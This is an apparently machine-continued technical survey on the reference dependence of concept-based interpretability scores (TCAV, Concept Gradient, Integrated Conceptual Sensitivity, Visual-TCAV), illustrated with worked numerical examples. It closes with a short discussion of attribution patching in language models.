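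In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognize melanoma and built CAVs for concepts dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random images as the contrast set, the CAV classifiers were right 50–65% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. Using images without the structure instead raised accuracy to 60–75%. But the CAVs for opposite concepts were then often more similar to each other than to the CAVs for any other concept. For example, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative similarity with all the others.

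Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared contrast set is the cause, and an example with class means shows how it could be. Suppose regular structures have the mean (1, 0), irregular ones (−1, 0) and random images (0, 0). Subtracting the random mean gives two opposite directions. If we instead subtract the mean of images without the structure, say (0, −3), the directions become (1, 3) and (−1, 3), with a cosine of 0.8. Both now point mainly from "no structure" to "some structure". The TCAV scores were similar with either contrast set, but Nicolson and colleagues trusted neither, because agreement between two bad directions doesn't show that the scores are right.

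The same thing happens in language models. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested whether the concept vector for a mathematical structure separates its instances from other objects. It mostly did not. A random instance outscored a random non-instance with probability between 0.44 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. Subtracting the average activation for false statements of the form "x is a c" from the average for true ones did capture membership. Both vectors are differences of means, so the failure came from which texts were averaged, where in the text the activations were read, and what was subtracted.

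### Classifier directions and relative directions

A trained classifier also depends on the contrast set in another way, because its direction reflects the spread of the activations as well as their means. Suppose concept examples differ from the contrast set by the signal in the PatternAttribution example, (1, 0), and both sets vary strongly along its distractor, (1, 1). The difference of means is then (1, 0), but the best classifier's direction is close to (1, −1), which cancels the distractor. For a readout s = c₁ + 2c₂, the slope is 1 along the difference of means and −0.71 along the classifier's direction.

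*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrates this divergence with simulated two-dimensional activations. The difference of means recovered the true concept direction, while the classifier's direction deviated from it to reduce the variance. Classifier directions also changed with the regularization strength and the random seed, particularly when data were scarce. A classifier is still the right tool for testing whether a layer encodes a concept. But if v is supposed to describe how activations change when the concept appears, as it is in TCAV, I think the difference of means is the better choice.

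One response is to state the contrast explicitly, as the relative CAVs of Kim and colleagues do. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) extends this idea by treating each handwritten digit as a concept and building a direction for every ordered pair. Walker finds pairs of activations on either side of the boundary between two digits and fits a vector to their differences. The direction toward 0 depends on the starting digit. The direction from 7 to 0 resembles the one from 9 to 0 but not the one from 6 to 0.

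Walker also tested whether relative directions add up, meaning that the direction from one digit to a second plus the direction from the second to a third matches the direction from the first to the third. Differences of means do this exactly, since (μ₁ − μ₂) + (μ₂ − μ₃) = μ₁ − μ₃, if they are not rescaled to unit length. In Walker's network, the sum was closest to the correct direct vector in most cases, and more often for boundary vectors than for CAVs. Where the directions don't add up, we can't convert a score against one contrast set into a score against another by addition.

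### Why a linear readout gives a score of 0 or 1

With a linear readout, S = w·v at every activation, so the sensitivity is positive for all the zebra pictures or for none of them, and the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0. In the table above, it is 1 when the contrast set is random photographs or spotted textures and 0 when it is fences. Explaining a probability instead of a raw score makes no difference in a two-class network, because the sigmoid is increasing and so preserves the sign. Nicolson and colleagues note this result and therefore don't compute TCAV scores in layers with no nonlinearity after them.

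Averaging over many CAVs hides the problem. With a linear readout, an average score of 0.6 means that 60% of the contrast samples gave a direction with a positive slope, not that 60% of the pictures responded positively to the concept. If 300 of 500 runs score 1 and the rest score 0, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 0.022, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5 and easily passes the significance test. The same split over 20 runs would not be significant. With enough runs, the test can therefore detect a slight but consistent tilt in the direction, however small the slope along it.

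Schrouff and colleagues' network for red and green bars is an example. Each noisy, black image contains one horizontal or vertical bar. A small ReLU network learned to classify the bar's orientation and was correct on every test image. Color was irrelevant to the task, and the researchers confirmed that it had little effect on the network's output. Changing a bar's color moved the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average. Yet the CAV for red against green separated the two colors perfectly in all three layers, and color's TCAV scores were significant in two of them. Color's influence appeared to be positive in the first two layers and negative in the third.

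The individual scores were even less stable. When Schrouff and colleagues resampled the examples used to train the CAVs, scores for irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1 instead of settling near 0.5. They measured this by subtracting a concept's score in a network that doesn't depend on it from its score in a network that does, which should ideally give 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Across two concepts and three layers, three of the six medians were 0.00 and the other three were at least 0.93.

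These networks have nonlinear layers, so the 0-or-1 result doesn't strictly apply, but the mechanism is the same. If the slope along the color direction is tiny but has the same sign for nearly all images, the score is still near 0 or 1, because it counts only signs. Retraining the CAV tilts it slightly, which can flip the sign for all the images together. Swapping the red and green sets would also flip the signs, because it replaces v with −v. Any score q would then become 1 − q, unless some slopes are exactly zero.

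Using more examples doesn't fix this. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies how CAVs vary with the random examples, and the variance of the direction shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of examples N grows. But Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain that a neutral concept's score can still be random however precisely we know the direction, because the score jumps where the slope crosses zero. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function of αS that is 1/2 at zero and close to 0 or 1 for steep slopes. They also advise using all the examples for a single CAV, since splitting them among many makes each one noisier. The smooth count should help with cases like the bars, but the score still depends as much on the contrast set, and it now also depends on the size of the slopes, and hence on their units, unless α changes with them.

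Schrouff and colleagues turned instead to their path-based score, which brings c′ back.

### Concept Gradient

A different objection to CAVs is that they assume a straight direction, while a network may encode a concept along a curve. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the direction with a concept model g that takes an activation z and returns the amount of the concept, c = g(z). It can be a neural network, for example a copy of the original one retrained to predict the concept. The goal is the slope of the output with respect to the concept itself. If the activation is a single number, the chain rule gives it directly as s′(z)/g′(z). For many units and possibly several concepts, the formula becomes

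CG(z) = ∇g(z)† ∇s(z)

where † marks the pseudo-inverse, which does the job of an inverse for matrices that don't have one.

To speak of changing the output by changing c, we need a map h that turns an amount of the concept back into an activation, with g(h(c)) = c. A layer may have hundreds of units and the concept is one number, so there are infinitely many such maps. Differentiating g(h(c)) = c shows what they have in common:

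∇h(c) = ∇g(z)† + G⊥

Here G⊥ can be any movement that leaves the concept unchanged to first order. Concept Gradient sets G⊥ to zero, which selects the shortest step in activation space that raises the concept by one unit. Bai and colleagues justify this with the example of changing the color in an image. One could also change the shape, but they consider it natural to change only the color.

In the zebra readout, let the concept be stripes, g = c₁. One inverse of g adds a unit of stripes and leaves the spots unchanged, which gives a slope of 2. Another also adds three units of spots, which gives a slope of 2 − 3 = −1. Concept Gradient uses the first. Choosing an inverse is partly like choosing a reference, because it determines which altered activation we compare with the original.

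For a single concept, the formula simplifies to

CG(z) = ∇g·∇s / ‖∇g‖²

If g is linear, with gradient v, this is v·∇s/‖v‖². Conceptual sensitivity is v·∇s/‖v‖, so the two always have the same sign and produce the same TCAV score, but their sizes can differ greatly. Bai and colleagues give the example of a network that computes y = 0.1x₀ + x₁. The concepts are the two inputs, so the correct slopes are 0.1 and 1. The hidden layer scales down the first input, with h₀ = 0.01x₀ and h₁ = x₁. In terms of the hidden units, y = 10h₀ + h₁, and the concepts are c₀ = 100h₀ and c₁ = h₁.

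| Concept | v | v·∇s | Divided by ‖v‖ | Divided by ‖v‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | (100, 0) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| c₁ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the norm ranks c₀ first, but dividing by its square correctly ranks c₁ first. Conceptual sensitivity measures the change in output per unit of activation, while Concept Gradient measures it per unit of concept. The two differ here because a step of length one along h₀ changes the concept by 100 units.

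The square doesn't solve the scaling problem in general, because "shortest" also depends on the scale of each unit. Let g = z₁ + z₂ and s = 2z₁ − z₂, so that the Concept Gradient is 1/2. If we store the first unit as u = 10z₁ and divide the next layer's weight by ten, the network's output doesn't change. But the concept is now written 0.1u + z₂, the readout is 0.2u − z₂, and the Concept Gradient is (0.02 − 1)/1.01 = −0.97. The sign has flipped, and a TCAV score based on this direction would fall from 1 to 0. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how the network represents its inputs. A difference of means is safer here because its slope keeps its sign, since s(μ₊) − s(μ₋) is a difference between two outputs and doesn't depend on the units of the activation.

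When several concepts are explained together, each concept's gradient also depends on which other concepts are held fixed. Let y = x₀ + x₁, c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The gradients are 1 for c₀ and about 1.09 for c₁ when each concept is taken separately (the paper's appendix prints 1.01), but −9 and 10 when they are taken jointly, because y = −9c₀ + 10c₁. To raise c₀ by one while c₁ stays the same, x₁ has to fall by ten, so y falls by nine. Bai and colleagues remark that gradients in this example are "invariant to reference points", which is true in that they are the same at every input. But including c₁ in the set of concepts changes the gradient for c₀ from 1 to −9.

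### How well Concept Gradient works

In their synthetic test, Bai and colleagues trained a network to predict y = 0.36c₀ + 0.23c₁ from two inputs, where the concepts are c₀ = sin(0.54x₀) and c₁ = sin(0.92x₁). The correct slopes are therefore 0.36 and 0.23 for every input. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for conceptual sensitivity, depending on the layer. Some of that gap may come from a difference in units, because sensitivity to a vector of length one need not equal a slope per unit of concept.

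The main test on real data used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as bill shape and eye color. The researchers ranked the attributes by importance for each photograph and measured recall, the share of the bird's actual attributes that made the top 30:

| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

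This is a large improvement, but recall measures whether a method finds attributes that the bird has, whether or not the network used them. If a network recognized every species by its bill alone, a correct explanation would have low recall. The squared norm also contributes little to the improvement. On Inception v3, recall was 0.98 with no normalization, with either kind of norm and with cosines, so the benefit must come from the nonlinear concept model. Explaining all the attributes jointly lowered recall to 0.31.

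The result also depends on the choice of concept model. When Bai and colleagues computed the gradients at the input, recall was 0.87 to 0.95 if the concept model had the same architecture as the network, but 0.49 to 0.62 if it didn't. Two models can give similar estimates of how much of a concept is present and still have different gradients, just as two classifiers can separate the same sets along different directions.

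A last experiment used data from 1,700 heart attack patients. One model used 112 measurements to predict death, others predicted complications, and Concept Gradient scored how much each complication mattered to the predicted risk. A second heart attack (3.5) and chronic heart failure (3.3) scored highest and angina (−1.4) scored lowest, which broadly agrees with the medical literature. But the agreement is loose. Rupture of the heart muscle is usually fatal, yet it scored 1.6, lower than atrial fibrillation (2.3), which less than doubles the risk of death.

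### The point and the layer

When the readout is nonlinear, the slope also depends on where we take it. In the earlier example, s = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, the slope in c₁ is 1 − 2c₂, which is 1 without the second concept and −1 with it. If 70 of 100 test pictures lack the second concept, the TCAV score for the first is 0.7. In a test set with the opposite mix, it is 0.3. TCAV therefore replaces the single reference with the activations of all the pictures in the class. A different sample of the class can change the score even if the CAV and the network stay the same.

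The choice of layer matters because no single direction in a later layer matches a given direction in an earlier one. A small step u in the earlier layer becomes the step Ju in the later one, where J is the matrix of derivatives between them, and in a nonlinear network J differs from input to input. Nicolson and colleagues prove a stricter version of this for steps of finite size. They also found contradictions between layers in experiments on artificial images of colored and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the CAV classifiers were over 93% accurate in both.

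To see how common this is, they scored the agreement between layers from 0 (an even split between positive and negative) to 1 (all the same). The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. So layers usually agree, but 23% of the scores for the artificial images and 14% for the ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign from the rest. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists the same inconsistency among the known weaknesses of CAV scores, along with sensitivity to the choice of examples and a tendency to absorb the effects of correlated concepts.

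Taking gradients at a single point removes the need for a path's starting point, but it still requires a comparison. A TCAV score is hard to interpret without knowing the contrast set, the layer and the inputs at which the analyst computed the slopes. If a score uses the size of the slopes, the reader also needs to know the scale of the activations. When the concept direction comes from a classifier, that scale can even change the sign of the slopes.

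## How much do concept scores from integrated gradients change with the reference?

TCAV made color look important in a network that hardly used it, because it counts the signs of slopes and ignores their size. To measure size as well, Schrouff and colleagues combined CAVs with integrated gradients. This again required a starting point for the path, and they tried several on networks whose relevant concepts they knew.

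### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

Their score, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), multiplies the distance covered along the concept direction by the average slope in that direction:

ICS(z, z′) = (z − z′)·v × ∫₀¹ ∇p(z′ + α(z − z′))·v dα

Here z is the input's activation, z′ is the reference activation, v is a CAV of length one, and p is the predicted probability of the class. If v belongs to a set of perpendicular directions that together make up the activation, ICS is the IG score for that concept's coordinate. Schrouff and colleagues score a concept for a whole class by averaging ICS over many pictures.

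Replacing v with −v reverses the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same for any reference that doesn't depend on v. Swapping the red and green example sets therefore leaves ICS unchanged, although it reverses a TCAV score. A positive ICS means that moving from the reference to the input along the concept's line, whichever direction that is, raised the probability. It doesn't show that the concept is present or that it favors the class.

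### Starting where the network is undecided

Most of the references that Schrouff and colleagues call "uninformative" are activations of particular images: black, white, random noise, and the pixel-by-pixel mean or median of the dataset. The maximum-entropy reference instead depends on the input. It is the activation nearest to z at which the network gives every class the same probability, or p = 0.5 for two classes.

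If only a weighted sum and a sigmoid follow the chosen layer, we can work out ICS from this reference exactly. Let L = w·z + b be the raw score, so that p = σ(L), where σ is the sigmoid. The nearest undecided activation lies straight across the boundary where the raw score is zero:

z′ = z − L × w/‖w‖²

The distance covered along v is then L(w·v)/‖w‖². At a point with raw score u, the slope along v is (w·v)σ′(u). Since u rises evenly from 0 to L, the average of σ′(u) is (σ(L) − σ(0))/L, or (p − 0.5)/L. Multiplying the distance by the average slope cancels L:

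ICS = (w·v)²/‖w‖² × (p − 0.5) = cos²(v, w) × (p − 0.5)

w·v is squared because it enters twice, once through the distance and once through the slope. Squaring removes the sign, so whenever the network predicts the class, every concept whose direction isn't exactly perpendicular to w gets a positive score, even if the concept lowers the class score.

We can see this by passing the zebra readout, s = 2c₁ − c₂ + 0.5, through a sigmoid. The squared cosines are 4/5 for stripes and 1/5 for spots. The first two rows of the table are for pictures A and B, and each pair lists stripes, then spots.

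| Picture | Probability of zebra | Undecided reference | Scores from it | Scores from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.996 | (0.8, 2.1) | +0.40, +0.10 | +0.45, −0.07 |
| (1, 2) | 0.62 | (0.8, 2.1) | +0.10, +0.02 | +0.47, −0.47 |
| (0, 3) | 0.08 | (1, 2.5) | −0.34, −0.08 | 0, −0.55 |
| (3, 9) | 0.08 | (4, 8.5) | −0.34, −0.08 | +1.09, −1.64 |

The spots concept scores +0.10 in picture A only because the picture has fewer spots than the undecided reference. The same happened earlier with the reference (2.5, 4).

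A bigger problem appears in the last two rows, where one picture has no stripes and the other has as many as picture A, yet their scores from the undecided reference are identical. The formula depends on a picture only through its predicted probability, so stripes score four times as much as spots in every picture. For explaining a single prediction, these scores add no information beyond the probability and the two cosines.

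Schrouff and colleagues consider it an advantage that the formula doesn't depend on the length of w, whereas conceptual sensitivity does. They also warn that squaring the cosine can make the score very small if the CAV is poorly estimated. A CAV with a cosine of 0.3 to the weights can score at most 0.045. In a layer with 2,048 units, the squared cosine between a random direction and the weights averages 1/2,048.

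### Removing the concept

The other references start from the input's own activation and take out the concept. The concept-forgetting reference moves a chosen distance λ against the concept direction:

z′ = z − λv

The concept-occluding reference chooses the distance separately for each input, so that z′ lands on the boundary of the classifier that produced the CAV. In both cases the path runs exactly along v. No other perpendicular coordinate changes, so they all get an IG score of zero, and by completeness the concept gets the entire difference in output:

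ICS = p(z) − p(z′)

This holds for any readout for which IG is complete, and computing it takes two runs of the network instead of an integral. But each concept now has its own reference, so the scores of several concepts are no longer parts of a common total.

The strength λ has a large effect. For picture A, with the same sigmoid readout, the scores are:

| λ | Stripes | Spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.025 | −0.003 |
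| 3 | +0.618 | −0.004 |
| 5 | +0.985 | −0.004 |
| 100 | +0.996 | −0.004 |

Removing one of the three units of stripes barely changes the probability because the sigmoid has leveled off. Removing five units leaves a picture with −2 units of stripes, which may not correspond to anything. Spots get the correct sign this time, but their score is tiny because the probability is already 0.996 and cannot rise much.

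At λ = 100, even a concept with a slope of 0.1 would score +0.985, because a long enough step in any direction with a positive slope brings the probability close to zero. Schrouff and colleagues also note that a large λ makes every direction look relevant, but they leave the tuning of λ to future work. For confident predictions with this readout, the score at large λ approaches 1 for a positive slope and 0 for a negative one, so its average over the class is close to the TCAV score that ICS was meant to improve on.

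It is also unclear whether moving an activation along v removes the concept in a way a person would recognize. There may be no real input that produces the activation z′. Schrouff and colleagues did find inputs whose activations were mirrored across the CAV's boundary, which flipped the classifier's output for the concept. Those inputs looked identical to the originals, and the network's prediction stayed the same.

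### The bars, reference by reference

In the experiment with colored bars, Schrouff and colleagues fed each reference to the network that predicts whether a bar is vertical. The second column of the next table gives the network's probability for each reference. The last two columns follow from completeness, for a bar that the network classifies with near certainty.

| Reference | Probability of "vertical" | Total to attribute, vertical bar | Total to attribute, horizontal bar |
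|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| Average of the images | 66% | +0.34 | −0.66 |
| Black image | 62% | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| Maximum entropy | 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Average activation, first layer | 1% | +0.99 | −0.01 |

The network classifies the white image as vertical with certainty, even though it contains no bar. With white as the reference, there is therefore no increase in probability left to attribute for a vertical bar. The average image and the average activation also behave very differently as references, because the activation of the average image is not the average of the activations. Noise is just as misleading, because its mean probability is 60% even though the network confidently classifies each noise image as either vertical or horizontal.

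The gap between the last two columns is 1 in every row, since the reference cancels from the difference between two totals. Schrouff and colleagues likewise found that the range of ICS values depended on the reference, while the contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts was fairly consistent. They measured it as they had for TCAV, as a concept's score in a network that needs it minus its score in one that doesn't. Across the three layers, the median contrasts were:

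| Concept | From the black image | From maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0.36, 0.33, 0.42 | 0.46, 0.47, 0.35 |
| Color | 0.41, 0.45, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.36, 0.34 |

All twelve bar contrasts are clearly positive, so with either reference ICS separates the concept that matters from the one that doesn't, which TCAV often failed to do. But the trend across layers depends on the reference. The contrast for color rises toward the last layer when the path starts from black and falls when it starts from maximum entropy, so the two references lead to opposite conclusions about where in the network color matters most.

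### Objects pasted onto scenes

The second dataset shows ten kinds of objects, such as dogs and backpacks, pasted onto ten kinds of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The labels are balanced so that the object gives no clue to the scene. Schrouff and colleagues fine-tuned one network to name the object and another to name the scene. For the last layer of ResNet-50, just before the softmax, the median contrasts were:

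| Concept | Concept-forgetting, λ = 100 | Black image | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

This effect is far larger than in the bars experiment. The contrast for bamboo forest is about thirty times as large with the concept-forgetting reference as with maximum entropy. The order also changes, with bamboo forest first in two columns and last in the third.

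Earlier in the network, the choice of reference determines whether a concept appears to matter at all. Two blocks of layers before the output, the contrasts for the three scenes were between 0.31 and 0.53 with the concept-forgetting reference, at most 0.02 with the black image, and 0.00 with the maximum-entropy reference.

Much of the difference is geometric. The concept-forgetting path runs along v, so the whole step counts toward the distance. A path from a black image to a photograph changes thousands of coordinates and is usually almost perpendicular to any particular v, so very little of it counts. Schrouff and colleagues also attribute the difference to the large number of dimensions and to CAVs trained on too few examples. Training the CAVs on more images, made by flipping and recoloring the existing ones, improved the contrast when the reference came from concept-forgetting but had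 little effect when it was the black image.

The result also tests whether λ was too large. ICS from this reference is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. Since the contrast was 0.92, bamboo forest scored at most about 0.08 in the network that names objects. A step of 100 evidently did not make irrelevant directions look relevant there, although it might in a layer with smaller activations.

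An ICS near zero should be interpreted carefully when the path starts from an ordinary image. For the ImageNet class "basketball", with a white reference, TCAV gave the concepts of gender and race scores of 0.85 and 0.91. Their ICS values were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels, while the ball and the hoop scored highest. The network may make little use of gender or race, or the directions may have been poor. The CAV classifier for race was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ball and the hoop, and errors in v shrink ICS. Schrouff and colleagues say the result doesn't prove the network unbiased.

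### A user study and an application

Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether ICS helps people predict what a network will do. They showed 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners 40 pictures and asked whether an image classifier would label each one "zebra". Participants who saw no explanations were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw only the average scores for the class and 82% for those who also saw ICS scores for each picture.

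The improvement is large, but it may have little to do with concepts. If the probability of "zebra" stays near zero along the whole path, its slopes do too, and every concept scores about zero. A participant could then guess "not zebra" without knowing which concepts the scores belonged to. For one of the study's pictures, which showed a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all the scores were zero and the network did not answer "zebra". Each participant in this group saw only one set of scores, so we also can't tell from the study whether another reference would have helped them more.

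Applied work often uses a conventional reference. Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, combined TCAV with IG to explain a network that predicts household income from aerial photographs of Paris. They describe a black image as the usual reference for pictures and report results only for that reference. The scores for vegetation were highest in rich areas, and they conclude that adding vegetation there would raise the predicted income.

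That conclusion is about slopes, but an IG score also depends on how far the photograph is from the reference. High-income areas could therefore score highly just because they are greener. The study's analysis supports this possibility, since the activations for these areas were the most similar to the vegetation CAV.

### How Visual-TCAV computes its score

The evidence so far suggests that the reference matters a great deal. The main evidence on the other side comes from Visual-TCAV, which De Santis and colleagues first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026. It works on the feature maps of an image network, which are grids of activations that record where in the picture each channel responds. The calculation has five steps:

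1. Compute IG for every unit in the layer, starting from all zeros and explaining the raw class score.
2. Set negative attributions to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to a number between 0 and 1. This number is the class's rise in raw score above the reference, divided by the largest rise of any class.
3. Turn the CAV into one weight per channel, set negative weights to zero, and divide by the largest weight.
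4. Draw a concept map that shows where the picture contains the concept. A value of 0 corresponds to a typical response in random images and 1 to a typical response in the concept examples.
5. Multiply the attributions by the channel weights and the concept map, then add everything up.

In one example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

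Scores still depend on the reference after clipping and rescaling, even when the readout is linear. Here, stripes and spots are two channels, and we assume that "zebra" has the largest rise of any class, so the rescaled attributions add up to 1. For picture A, the IG scores for stripes and spots from the reference (0, 0) are +6 and −1, which become 1 and 0. From the dataset mean, (2, 1.5), they are +2 and +0.5, which become 0.8 and 0.2. From (2.5, 4), they are +1 and +3, which become 0.25 and 0.75. Rescaling removes the differences in the total, which is 5, 2.5 and 4 before clipping, but each channel's share still changes with the reference.

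### The reference test

De Santis and colleagues compared the all-zero reference with two others. One was the mean feature map of a pool of random photographs, and the other was random noise with the same mean and a matching spread, drawn anew for each picture. They used seven layers from each of three ImageNet networks, and 200 pictures for each of five class-concept pairs: zebra and striped, honeycomb and honeycombed, crossword puzzle and chequered, waffle iron and waffled, and French horn and brass.

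| Network | Reference | Mean absolute difference from zero reference | Rank correlation with zero reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | Mean | 0.016 | 0.980 |
| InceptionV3 | Noise | 0.027 | 0.969 |
| ResNet50V2 | Mean | 0.017 | 0.988 |
| ResNet50V2 | Noise | 0.009 | 0.980 |
| VGG16 | Mean | 0.009 | 0.987 |
| VGG16 | Noise | 0.023 | 0.977 |

They conclude that the attributions are "largely robust to reasonable IG baseline choices". The numbers support this for the comparison they made. But the rank correlation only compares the order of pictures for a single concept, such as which of 200 zebra photographs scores highest for "striped". With a linear readout and the same reference for every picture, plain IG scores would keep that order exactly, whatever the reference. The test included only one concept per class, so it could not show whether "striped" would still outrank "horse" in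 the same photograph. Based on a linear model, we would expect the choice of reference to affect that ranking.

The method also limits how much the scores could change. Steps 3 and 4 don't use the IG reference, so the channel weights and the concept map were identical in all three conditions. If photographs differ mostly in how strongly the concept map responds, the map largely determines their order before IG is applied. Clipping also prevents the scores from changing sign.

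The absolute differences are harder to judge without the scores themselves, because a difference of 0.005 is negligible for a score of 0.5 but large for a score of 0.01. With the mean reference, the differences grew from 0.005 in the earliest layer to 0.027 in the latest, which De Santis and colleagues attribute to the larger scores in later layers.

In the last layer, the small changes in ranking may come from the method's own processing. Kůr and colleagues treat average pooling followed by the final weighted sum as an affine readout. In a network that ends this way, changing a fixed reference adds the same constant to a unit's IG score for every picture, so only the clipping, the rescaling and the concept map, which all vary with the picture, could change the ranking.

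None of the three references removes the concept. De Santis and colleagues came closer in a different experiment, where they gradually reduced the part of the feature maps that lies along the CAV to its average level in random images and recorded how far the class score fell. They ranked two or three concepts per class by this drop and compared the ranking with the one from the zero-reference attributions. The rank correlation was 1.00 in three networks and 0.75 in InceptionV3.

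This is some evidence that the order of concepts can survive a change of reference. However, these concepts differed greatly in importance, and concepts of similar importance would be a harder test. In the ImageNet version of ResNet50V2, restoring the top-ranked concept raised the class score by 4.23 on average over the steps, compared with 0.49 for the second and 0.02 for the third.

### Which comparisons survive

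The results for ICS and Visual-TCAV are compatible because the two methods were tested on different comparisons. In an additive model, changing the reference does not change how pictures rank for a concept, as long as all pictures share the same reference. They do with Visual-TCAV's mean reference, but with its noise reference each picture gets its own noise. Consistent with this, the rank correlation was lower with noise in all three networks.

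The maximum-entropy reference violates the condition more seriously, because it changes with each picture to the nearest point on the boundary. That is why the pictures (0, 3) and (3, 9) got the same score for stripes. The concept-forgetting reference also changes with the picture. If the explained output is a raw score with a linear readout, this reference gives every picture the same score, λ(w·v), which is conceptual sensitivity multiplied by a constant. The concept-occluding reference works better in this case. It preserves the order of pictures because it always resets the concept to the same value.

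ICS also differs from Visual-TCAV in explaining a probability rather than a raw score. The sigmoid that produces the probability makes the concepts interact, so the order of pictures by concept score can change even between two fixed references. Pictures A and B share the undecided reference (0.8, 2.1), from which stripes score 0.40 in A and 0.10 in B. From (0, 0), stripes score 0.45 in A and 0.47 in B, although A has three times as many stripes. With raw scores, A would rank first from both references.

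The reference cancels when we compare two inputs to one additive model, but it may not cancel when we compare the object network with the scene network, because they have different slopes and activations. The contrast between the two networks for bamboo forest was not similar with different references.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, split IG scores among the routes that a signal can take through a network. In a small digit classifier, they scored the 16,384 routes from one hidden unit to the output for "3", using black, gray, white and average images as references. For most pictures, at least 80% of the strongest routes with the black reference were also among the strongest with each of the other references.

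That stability arises partly because all these routes pass through the same unit. If the slopes after the unit were constant, changing the reference would multiply every route's score by the same factor and keep their ranking by size. But the unit's net contribution, which is closer to what a concept score measures, varied somewhat between references.

On most pictures almost every route kept its sign, but on a few almost every route reversed. Liu and colleagues found that reversals occurred only when the unit's activation for the picture lay between its activations for the two references. The picture's activation is then above one reference and below the other, so its distances from them have opposite signs. The zebra example follows the same rule. The references are (0, 0) and (2.5, 4). Picture A has 1 unit of spots, which is between the references' 0 and 4, and the attribution to spots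 changes from −1 to +3. Its 3 units of stripes exceed both references' values, 0 and 2.5, and the attribution to stripes stays positive.

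## What serves as the reference inside language models?

Visual-TCAV and ICS score concepts that people have chosen in advance and illustrated with examples. Researchers who study language models more often start from units they find inside the network and then work out what each one responds to. A unit can be a single neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Either one has a number for every token of a text, which we can treat as a concept coordinate. With text, the reference can also be a second prompt that differs from the original in one word, while a comparable reference is rarely available for photographs.

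### One pair of prompts, three references

A language model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The output to explain, m, is the raw score of "are" minus the raw score of "is". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) used such pairs to find the circuit, or small set of units, that produces subject-verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did the same with single neurons of the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

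The direct way to measure a unit's effect is activation patching. One runs the model on "The parents", overwrites the unit's activation v with its value v′ from "The parent", and records how far m falls. This takes one run per unit, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, almost 459,000 for each token. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

A = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

The gradient is computed on the original prompt. One forward pass on each prompt and a single backward pass give every term in the formula for every unit. If v′ is zero, the formula becomes gradient times activation, so v′ is the reference.

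Suppose a layer has only three features, and m = 2p + 0.5f + 0.5g − 5. Feature p responds to plural nouns, f to family members, and g is equally active on every prompt that starts with "The". On "The parents", p = 3, f = 2 and g = 4, so m = 4.

| Reference | Values of p, f, g | m at the reference | Score of p | Score of f | Score of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | −5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
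| Mean over prompts starting with "The" | 1, 0.5, 4 | −0.75 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "The parent" | 0.5, 2, 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in each row measure something different. With zero as the reference, they describe how all the active features together raise the output above that of an empty layer, so g gets credit even though it does the same on every prompt. Using the mean as the reference removes g and leaves whatever is unusual about this prompt, including its mention of family. Only the contrasting prompt isolates grammatical number, because the two prompts share everything else.

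The neurons that Arora and colleagues found with contrasting prompts are consistent with this. In a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one of the top-scoring neurons at the noun responds to plural nouns in several languages. Just before the verb, the top-scoring neurons mostly relate to the form the verb will take.

A contrasting prompt also hides any computation that both prompts require. If the model has to recognize "parent" as a noun before it can choose a verb, the units that do so are equally active on both prompts and score zero. The prompts must also match token by token, so that each unit has a counterpart at the same position. Ordinary text seldom comes in such pairs, so Arora and colleagues switch to a zero reference when they have only the original sentences.

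### From one slope to a path

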